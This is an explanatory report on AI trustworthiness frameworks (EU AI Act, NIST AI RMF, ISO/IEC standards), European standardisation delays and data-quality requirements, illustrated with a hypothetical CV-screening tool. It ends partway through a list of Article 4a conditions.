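# Trustworthiness frameworks for AI: data quality, dependability, human-centred design and human oversight

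## The main frameworks and their legal force

Governments and standards bodies call an AI system trustworthy if it can meet the justified expectations of those who rely on it, in a way that others can verify. Since about 2019 public bodies have issued many documents, commonly called frameworks, on what such a system needs. Some state ethical principles, some offer companies a working method, and others are statutes that carry fines. The attributes they recommend or require include data quality (how well data suit their purpose), dependability (the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably rely on), human-centred design (studying users, involving them and testing with them repeatedly) and human oversight (arrangements by which people can understand, monitor, correct or stop a system in use).

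A framework's legal force depends on who issued it and whether it is backed by legislation. Several frameworks can apply to one company at once, under different titles and from different dates.

### A job-application screening tool

Suppose a firm of twenty people sells software that reads job applications. An employer uploads a job description and several hundred CVs. The software gives each applicant a score and a short written assessment, and a recruiter works down the ranked list. The firm rents a language model from a large developer instead of training its own AI. It sends each CV to the model over the internet, with written instructions on how to assess it.

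A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, using software that adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it shapes how the model behaves, such as how well it follows instructions. The small firm might fine-tune the rented model on past hiring decisions if the developer sells that service, but it cannot redo the pretraining and will normally never see the pretraining data. European law calls such a model a general-purpose AI model because it can go into many different systems. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The screening tool would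 become an agent if it also looked up candidates' published work, wrote to them and booked the interviews.

The EU AI Act assigns these businesses roles, and its definitions are reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft technical standard from Europe's two main standards organisations. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. So the small firm is the provider of the screening tool, the large developer is the provider of the model inside it, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built such a tool for its own recruiters would be both provider and deployer, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

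### From principles to statutes

Ethics guidelines came first. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements that range from human oversight to accountability. A month later, the member governments of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles, which they revised in May 2024. Neither document is legally binding, so no regulator can fine the screening firm for ignoring them. They have had influence because later, more binding documents borrowed their vocabulary. For example, the EU AI Act closely follows OECD wording when it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

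NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which also adapts an OECD definition, sets out a method for putting principles into practice. NIST is the US government's standards and measurement agency, and a 2020 act of Congress directed it to produce the framework, but following it is voluntary. The method has four functions: an organisation sets policy and assigns responsibilities ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure"), and decides which risks to treat and how ("manage"). The screening firm might map the risk that its tool marks down applicants with career breaks, measure it by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the break, and manage it by rewriting the instructions or dropping the score. In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the method to generative AI, meaning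 systems that produce text, images or other content.

As of December 2026, NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The instruction on diversity seems most likely to affect this passage, which matters to anyone who wants to check a hiring tool for bias.

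The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the main management-system standard for AI, in 2023. Management-system standards concern how an organisation runs itself. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a catalogue entry, describes this one as a set of requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and improving an AI management system. An outside auditor can certify a company against it, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The screening firm has no legal duty to hold the certificate, but a large customer may require one in a contract, which would make the standard contractually binding on the firm.

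The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is binding law. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems and requires transparency for some others. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and those inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which also includes AI used in hiring, and it applies to foreign firms whose systems affect people in South Korea.

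Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, a counterpart for generative AI in 2024 and another for agents in January 2026. China uses both binding rules and guidance. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures have bound providers that offer generative AI services to the public. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 2.0 in September 2025, is guidance on risks and countermeasures.

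### Why the European dates moved

The high-risk part of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It was adopted on 8 July 2026 and entered into force six days before the original deadline. According to its preamble, technical standards and other guidance were late and national supervisory authorities were slow to be set up, so keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than legislators could justify.

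Much of the Act kept its timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 February 2025 for the original prohibitions and 2 August 2025 for the chapter on general-purpose models. Most of the remaining rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. So the developer of the rented model already has duties under the Act, while the high-risk duties of the firm that builds on it are a year away.

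### How a technical standard acquires legal effect

Standards could delay a law because EU product legislation sets the results a product must achieve and leaves the technical means to standards bodies. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's training data to be sufficiently representative, but it sets no measure or threshold for representativeness. A small provider could spend a lot on lawyers and statisticians and still not know whether it had done enough.

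A harmonised standard is meant to give providers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requests the standard from CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry. Once the standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if the text reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This "presumption of conformity" does not make the standard compulsory, since a provider may show compliance by other means. An authority can still act if it has evidence that a system falls short.

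Codes of practice carry less weight than standards. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, and it pointed their developers to a code of practice instead. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but under the European Union's amending regulation, codes of this kind give no presumption of conformity.

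The standards for high-risk systems have been delayed. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The first draft to reach a public enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management systems (the prefix "pr" marks a draft). The enquiry closed in January 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed both tests for approval: the number of national members in favour and the share of population they represent. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March to work through disputed ones.

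The second attempt succeeded. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *EN 18286*, 2026), and publication followed in July. CEN-CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), "This standard changes everything." According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026), the legal change came on 14 October 2026, when the standard became applicable after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

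EN 18286 chiefly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system with documented procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data management and monitoring. The separate standards on data sets, human oversight and accuracy are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on identifying and treating risks, went out for enquiry in May 2026. For most of the other standards, the latest detailed accounts are the trade unions' February newsletter and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

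| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | In the Official Journal; applicable since 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18229, part 2 in an earlier plan | Accuracy and robustness | Working-group draft on its way to the Commission, February 2026 | ETUC |
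| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under revision in February 2026; in development in July | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Under revision in February 2026; in development in July | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
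| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; in development in July | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language-processing systems | Approved with comments by February 2026; in development in July | ETUC, Portail Qualité |

The plan has changed. In February, prEN 18229 had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July, the first part had become three, and Luxembourg's list of major projects had no entry for accuracy and robustness, the subject closest to dependability. According to European Parliament Research, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development in October.

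Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act. CEN and CENELEC are considering adopting the standard as a European one, but ETUC notes that nobody intends it to be harmonised under the Act. Certified companies may still find EN 18286 easier to meet, because its draft came with an annex that maps the clauses of the two standards to each other.

These texts determine in practice what the law requires, so who writes them is now disputed. JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in 2025, and confidentiality rules cover its unfinished drafts. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, had asked the Commission in January 2025 which transparency rules bind CEN and CENELEC and how varied the committee's experts are. On 27 November 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission for more openness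 in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Who owes what for the screening tool

Hiring is an Annex III use, so from 2 December 2027 the small firm must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It will assess its own compliance, because among Annex III uses the Act requires outside assessment only for biometric systems. The missing standards therefore matter more to this firm than to a maker of medical devices, whose product an independent body may examine anyway. The employer's duties as deployer start on the same day and include using the tool as instructed and assigning competent people to oversee it. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to both businesses.

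The firm depends on facts that only the model's developer has. The amended Article 25, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when they give the model away. Failure to comply can lead to a fine. Without the clause, a firm of twenty people would have little leverage over a developer of that size. How much leverage the clause gives it will depend on developers' standard terms.

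Small providers may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and those without partner or linked companies may also meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way. The law still requires the same level of protection from the tool.

Supervision follows the division of roles. The Commission oversees the general-purpose model, and a national authority oversees the screening tool. If the large developer had built and sold the tool itself, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both.

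Outside the EU, the firm's obligations depend on where it sells. If it has customers in South Korea, it would be subject to the AI Basic Act. In the United States, following the NIST framework is voluntary unless a customer's contract or a law requires it.

The firm can also put off its European duties by launching before 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly from that date on, so the firm could go on selling the same design to private employers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers of language models often replace them and withdraw the old ones, so how long the firm can put off its duties will depend largely on whether moving to a new version of the rented model counts as a significant change.

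## What "trustworthy" means in these frameworks

*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The screening tool's stakeholders include the firm that sells it, the recruiters who use it and the applicants it scores. "Verifiable" means someone can measure the ability or demonstrate it with objective evidence.

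Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it doesn't require the expectations to be reasonable. If an employer wanted only fewer CVs to read, a tool that discarded every second one would meet the definition. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, ask instead whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use. Under the two ideas together, a system is trustworthy only if it meets justified expectations in a way that others can verify. The law settles many of those expectations. Applicants cannot justifiably expect an interview, but they can expect the tool not to mark them down for their sex, because discrimination law forbids it.

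### Trust, reliance and acceptable risk

Trust is an attitude that can be mistaken. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a system will behave as intended. People can have that confidence in a bad system or lack it in a good one. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill as saying that people often trust deceivers and often fail to trust those who are trustworthy.

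Efforts to improve trustworthiness can reduce trust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) gives the example of a British requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The requirement was meant to make research more trustworthy through openness, but it seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists. The difference between trust and trustworthiness matters for European policy, which has a commercial reason to want trust. A 2020 European Commission white paper called lack of trust a main factor holding back the use of AI. Legislatures can enforce trustworthiness to some extent through audits and penalties, but they cannot make people trust AI by law.

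People rely on a system when they act as if it will work. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review four hundred CVs may rely on a screening tool even if they think poorly of it. Applicants have to depend on the tool whether they trust it or not.

A risk is acceptable when someone judges that the harm still possible after precautions is tolerable. That person may not be among those who would suffer the harm.

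### A tool that everybody trusts

Suppose the screening tool's text extraction software runs the columns of two-column CVs together, and the language model gives the jumbled text a low score. Recruiters start at the top of the ranked list and find good candidates there. The people they hire do well, so the employer renews its subscription. Rejected applicants assume that somebody better got the job. Nobody reads the CVs at the bottom of the list or learns how those applicants would have performed.

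This tool is not trustworthy, even though everybody trusts it and relies on it, because applicants can justifiably expect it to score their qualifications and not their page layout. The firm may have judged the remaining risk acceptable in good faith because it did not know about the fault. Customer satisfaction is no evidence either way, because the customers never see the failures. Useful evidence would come from submitting the same CV in one column and in two, and comparing the scores.

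### Three lists of attributes

Frameworks break trustworthiness down into attributes that are easier to examine, but their lists differ. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists fifteen example characteristics alphabetically, from accountability to usability. Fairness is not among them, perhaps because the vocabulary covers all information technology, not just AI.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the relevant chapter of the US framework, has seven characteristics. A trustworthy AI system is:

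- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires and keeps doing so;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it resists attack and copes with unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
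- privacy-enhanced: its design protects personal information;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read strictly, this means that a screening tool with excellent security but poor fairness is a poor tool. In the same chapter, however, NIST tells organisations to balance the characteristics against each other and accepts that all seven rarely apply in every setting. The two statements are consistent if each characteristic that matters in a given use has a minimum level and organisations make trade-offs only above it. NIST leaves the choice of measures and minimum levels to human judgement.

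The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group began with three broader conditions. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary page, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covers the social environment as well as the technology. Each condition is necessary and none is sufficient, in the wording that The IT Law Wiki reproduces. The group then set seven requirements, which Laux and colleagues list:

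1. human oversight, and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves
2. safety and technical robustness
3. good data governance and protection of privacy
4. transparency about the system and its decisions
5. fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability for the system and its results

The European and NIST lists each have seven items and overlap heavily. But human oversight, which is first on the European list, is not one of NIST's characteristics, and the European item on well-being has no counterpart on NIST's list.

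All these lists depend on three premises that the frameworks rarely state: an organisation can specify the attributes, it can verify them, and a system that has them deserves reliance. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* comes close to stating all three when it describes seven requirements that systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy" and an assessment list to help verify each one.

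### Can the attributes be specified?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the Expert Group, thought the group had specified too little. In an article published with the guidelines in April 2019, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* prints extracts from the article.

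Part of his complaint was about how the group worked. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) reports that the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They proposed ruling out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and four were specialists in ethics. Metzinger (2019) made the same protest in slides for a European Parliament panel weeks before publication.

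Even so, Metzinger himself considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and Klöver and Fanta found them unusually concrete compared with earlier codes. As Laux and colleagues point out, the guidelines still treat some rights, such as human dignity, as beyond any balancing, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development should not go ahead in that form. However, the guidelines do not list the uses to which this rule applies.

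The AI Act later restored some of what the group had cut. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not cover military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

Metzinger's criticism therefore applies to the 2019 text more than to the premise. Public bodies can specify attributes when they are willing to, but much of the work is unfinished, including the European standards on data sets and human oversight. Language model researchers have not agreed on definitions either. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers by hand for *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* and found 18 different definitions of trust or trustworthiness.

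### Can anyone verify them?

In standards, verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. According to a note that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces, it gives no assurance beyond that. Validation confirms that the system fulfils the requirements of its intended use. The screening firm's tool would pass verification against a specification that never mentions page layout. Only validation on the kinds of CV that people really send would find the fault.

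*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, compares AI with a program that sorts numbers. Any set of numbers has one correct order, so a single wrong answer reveals a bug. An AI system's accuracy is the proportion of its decisions that are correct, so it can be high even if the system fails the same small group of people every time. The report proposes numerical measures for technical principles such as robustness and for some socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, but not for social principles such as accountability.

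Laux and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the AI Act replaces trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They were writing about the 2021 proposal and about public authorities, but Article 9(5) of the final Act still requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable. The provider runs the risk assessment, so a company selling a product largely decides what is acceptable to other people. Laux and colleagues also object to classifying systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy before they reach the market. They argue that trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through repeated checks, communication and accountability, both in the technology and in the institutions that use it. Technical research by Pu and colleagues supports this emphasis on maintenance, citing evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety and warning that verification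 results can become invalid when a system changes the procedure by which it improves itself.

One answer is that the Act uses risk only as a stand-in for trustworthiness. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes risk as the basis for assigning "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark required for high-risk systems, with regulators supervising the process. Some threshold of acceptable risk is also hard to avoid, since no useful system is free of risk. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared two drafts of the risk rule, one based on reducing risks "as far as possible" and the other on what is "reasonably" acceptable. It found the second more compatible with promoting trustworthy AI while keeping the regulatory burden proportionate. The Act also requires risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after sale, so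 its risk threshold is less final than Laux and colleagues suggest.

Their point about who judges is harder to answer. The firm with the two-column fault assesses its own compliance, so it could attach the CE mark honestly. Employers would then know that the firm had followed a procedure, which is useful, but the tool would still misread CVs.

### Does such a system deserve reliance?

Ryan accepts that people can rely on AI but denies that they can trust it. He identifies five elements of trust between people. The person who trusts has confidence in the other, believes the other is competent, and is vulnerable to what the other does. If let down, that person may feel betrayed, and not just disappointed as they would be by a broken lift. The person also expects the other to act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship. On Ryan's account, AI can meet the first three conditions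 but not the last two, because it has no feelings and nobody can hold it morally responsible.

Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to illustrate that trust, unlike reliance, depends on motive. A sexist employer treats women on the staff well, but only from fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on the employer's conduct but have no reason to trust the employer. Some philosophers reply that people can trust a network of humans and machines. Ryan answers that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff.

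Much of this dispute is about what "trustworthy" means. The ISO/IEC definition does not mention goodwill, and it applies to products, data and organisations. If the word means only fit to rely on, a machine can be trustworthy. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes much the same distinction as Ryan, in which people rely on the system to act as expected and trust its developers not to exploit their confidence. Potter's employer might even be good enough for applicants, because a firm that tests for bias only for fear of a fine still tests for it, although it may stop when enforcement stops.

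Ryan's practical worry still applies under the changed definition. Calling an AI system trustworthy can draw attention away from the people who built it, and "the AI got it wrong" is a convenient excuse. Frameworks reduce this danger when they assign duties to named parties, as the AI Act does for providers and deployers, but the objection remains strong against frameworks that do not.

Metzinger, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", also argued that a dishonest government or company with robust technology will do wrong more effectively. This is true however "trustworthy" is defined. For example, an employer could use a reliable and secure screening tool to keep out older applicants. So the third premise needs a limit. The attributes can justify relying on a system only for a particular use, and only if the organisations using it keep to that use.

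### Where the four attributes appear

The status of data quality, dependability, human-centred design and human oversight varies across these texts. Some documents name a given attribute as a requirement, some treat it as a means to another requirement, and others mention only the value behind it.

| Text | Data quality | Dependability | Human-centred design | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
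| Expert Group guidelines | Part of requirement 3 | Requirement 2, as robustness and safety | Part of requirement 5, as accessible design and stakeholder participation | Named in requirement 1 |
| EU AI Act | Named in Article 10 | Article 15, as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Value only: Article 1, "human-centric" AI | Named in Article 14 |
| NIST framework | Background: sections 3.1 and 3.7 | Sections 3.1 to 3.3, under other names | Background: section 3, input from interested parties | Means: sections 3.1 and 3.2; a procedure in Map 3.5 |
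| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Named in 3.2.10 | In parts: 3.2.4, 3.2.7, 3.2.8, 3.2.12, 3.2.13 and 3.2.17 | Result only: 3.2.21, usability | Precondition only: 3.2.5, controllability |
| OECD principles | Means: 1.5, traceable data sets | Principle 1.4, as robustness, security and safety | Value only: 1.2, human-centred values | Means: 1.2 and 1.4 |

Dependability has the widest support of any attribute, although none of the five texts uses the word as a heading. ISO/IEC covers it in separate entries for availability, integrity, reliability and safety, and does not list maintainability among its characteristics.

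The AI Act devotes an article to data quality. NIST treats poor data quality mostly as a source of other problems, such as bias from unrepresentative samples. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) reviews the literature and reduces it to six requirements. It likewise treats data governance as something that underlies the six requirements rather than as one of them.

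None of the five makes human-centred design, meaning a process of studying users and testing with them, a separate requirement. Article 1 of the Act, which *Beyond trustworthy AI* quotes, promotes "human-centric" AI as a goal, but a company can claim to share that goal without observing any recruiters using its product. The ISO/IEC list includes usability, but that is a result a good design process should produce.

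The Act makes human oversight a legal requirement, while Kowald and colleagues describe it as one way to protect human agency, meaning people's control over important parts of their own lives. ISO/IEC's nearest term is controllability, a property that lets a human "or another external agent" intervene. A system can be controllable even when nobody is monitoring it. A monitored system can still fail the people it affects. For example, a recruiter who checks a screening tool's top twenty CVs every morning is overseeing the tool, but will never see the applicants it wrongly ranked lower.

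## Data quality: what the frameworks require

*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) cites Wang and Strong's early definition of data quality as data that are "fit for use by data consumers". The international standard ISO/IEC 25012 defines quality more formally as how far data meet "stated and implied needs" in specified conditions of use, a definition reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024).

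The quality of a data set depends on what it is used for. Ten years of an employer's hiring records may be excellent material for a history of its recruitment but poor for testing a tool that will screen next month's applicants, because the jobs and the people applying have changed.

### Governance, privacy, lawful sourcing and fairness

Data governance concerns who has authority over data and how they exercise it. A firm with named data owners and complete records has good governance, even if those records show that its data are poor. Privacy protects the people the data describe. Lawful sourcing concerns whether the firm had the right to collect and use the data. A stolen database of CVs could still be accurate, complete and representative. Fairness concerns how a system treats people. Records of discriminatory hiring decisions can be accurate, and a model fine-tuned on them will learn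 to discriminate.

Data quality overlaps with confidentiality and privacy in these frameworks. ISO/IEC 25012 counts confidentiality as a trait of data quality. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners, includes privacy protection alongside accuracy and completeness in its account of the data-quality provisions of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. A claim that data are "high quality" therefore needs a list of the traits that were checked.

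### Traits and measures

ISO/IEC 25012 defines fifteen characteristics of data quality. Five belong to the data themselves: accuracy (the values are true), completeness (no expected values are missing), consistency (the values do not contradict each other), credibility (users can believe the values) and currentness (the values are of the right age). The others, such as availability and portability, depend partly or wholly on the computer system that holds the data.

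The ISO/IEC 5259 series adapts this list to machine learning. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), drops confidentiality and adds nine traits, including relevance, representativeness, balance and diversity. Many of the additions describe the data set as a whole, which matters because a data set can cover the wrong people even if every entry is accurate. The other parts cover vocabulary, management, processes and governance. The European edition of part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has the same text. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

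Most of the measures are simple ratios. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, gives this one for a whole data set:

completeness = values present ÷ (number of records × number of required fields)

In ETSI's example, five records from an industrial pump have five required fields each, so there should be 25 values. Three are missing, so completeness is 22 ÷ 25, or 88%.

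A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as "suitable for this job" on a CV. ETSI measures label quality against answers that experts have validated:

label accuracy = labels that match the experts' answer ÷ labels checked

Representativeness needs a comparison with the target population, meaning the people about whom the project will draw conclusions. One simple method is to divide both into groups and add up the differences:

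distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share in the data − share in the population|

The distance is 0 if the two have the same make-up and 1 if they have no group in common. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 minus a distance as the score for an ISO/IEC measure of how values are distributed. It classes the standard's "representativeness ratio" as impossible to automate because it needs an expert's judgement.

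Similar names can refer to different measures. ETSI's "representation bias" is a ratio of selection rates. In its example, a tool picks 80 of 100 applicants from one postcode area for interview and 56 of 100 from another. The ratio is 0.70, and a ratio below 0.8 often counts as a sign of bias. Because the two areas supply equal numbers of applicants, the ratio measures a difference in how the tool treats them, not who is missing from the data.

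Organisations hardly use the ISO/IEC measures, according to Jung and colleagues, because the standards do not explain how to count the values. The ratio for syntactic accuracy, for instance, uses the number of "syntactically accurate" values but gives no method for recognising them. The researchers wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested it by putting errors into a table of hospital data. When they replaced half the entries in a column with other entries from the same column, the score for syntactic accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.004 because every swapped value was still valid. A measure of semantic accuracy, in which a language model judged whether each value made sense in its row, fell by 0.567. Similarly, if the screening firm's software gave each CV another applicant's degree, a check for valid degree titles would find no errors.

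The ISO/IEC standard lets each organisation choose its own data quality characteristics, measures and acceptance criteria, so a firm could follow the standard faithfully and still set very low requirements.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 turns some of these traits into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. It covers training data, from which a model learns; validation data, which developers use to adjust the model and choose between versions; and testing data, which they keep back for a final, independent check.

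Paragraph 2 is about governance. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, reproduces the eight matters that a provider's practices must cover:

- design choices;
- how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
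- whether enough suitable data are available;
- possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them.

If the screening firm labels past applicants "good" when the employer hired them, the fourth item requires it to write down its assumption that the employer hired the right people.

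Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. They must also be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible", and must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers may meet these criteria with one data set or a combination. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the setting of use, so CVs from Dublin may not be enough to test a tool for employers in Warsaw.

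The qualifications in paragraph 3 make the duty achievable, since no large data set is free of errors, but they also weaken it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises "sufficiently representative", a phrase from the European Parliament's negotiating text, for making providers' obligation to deal with gaps in representation a matter of degree. The phrase leaves the provider to judge first what is sufficient, and outsiders will find that judgement hard to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that an auditor would need all of the training data, or a large random sample, to assess how representative the data are, and that existing policy often does not require that much access.

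*PETLP* (2025), a proposal for handling social media data in research, reads paragraph 3 as a duty about the statistical properties of the data set as a whole. On this reading, a provider may add random noise to protect individuals if tests show the data are still fit for purpose. The argument is sound for large groups but weaker for small ones, where a little noise can hide the pattern. This matters because paragraph 3 expressly mentions groups.

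The data sets the article covers depend on how the screening tool was developed. Paragraph 1 applies to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models". For systems developed without such techniques, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data. The rented model was trained, but the firm trains nothing itself and cannot inspect the web-scale data its supplier used. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through almost the same case with staff of a bank and likewise hold the recruitment system's provider responsible for final compliance. Whichever paragraph applies, the firm's testing data, which it can control, must meet the criteria.

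### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Testing whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so a firm can compare applicants by age or sex under the ordinary rules.

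The AI Act originally contained a permission in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems only. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a. Processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
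2. Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
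6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not suffice.

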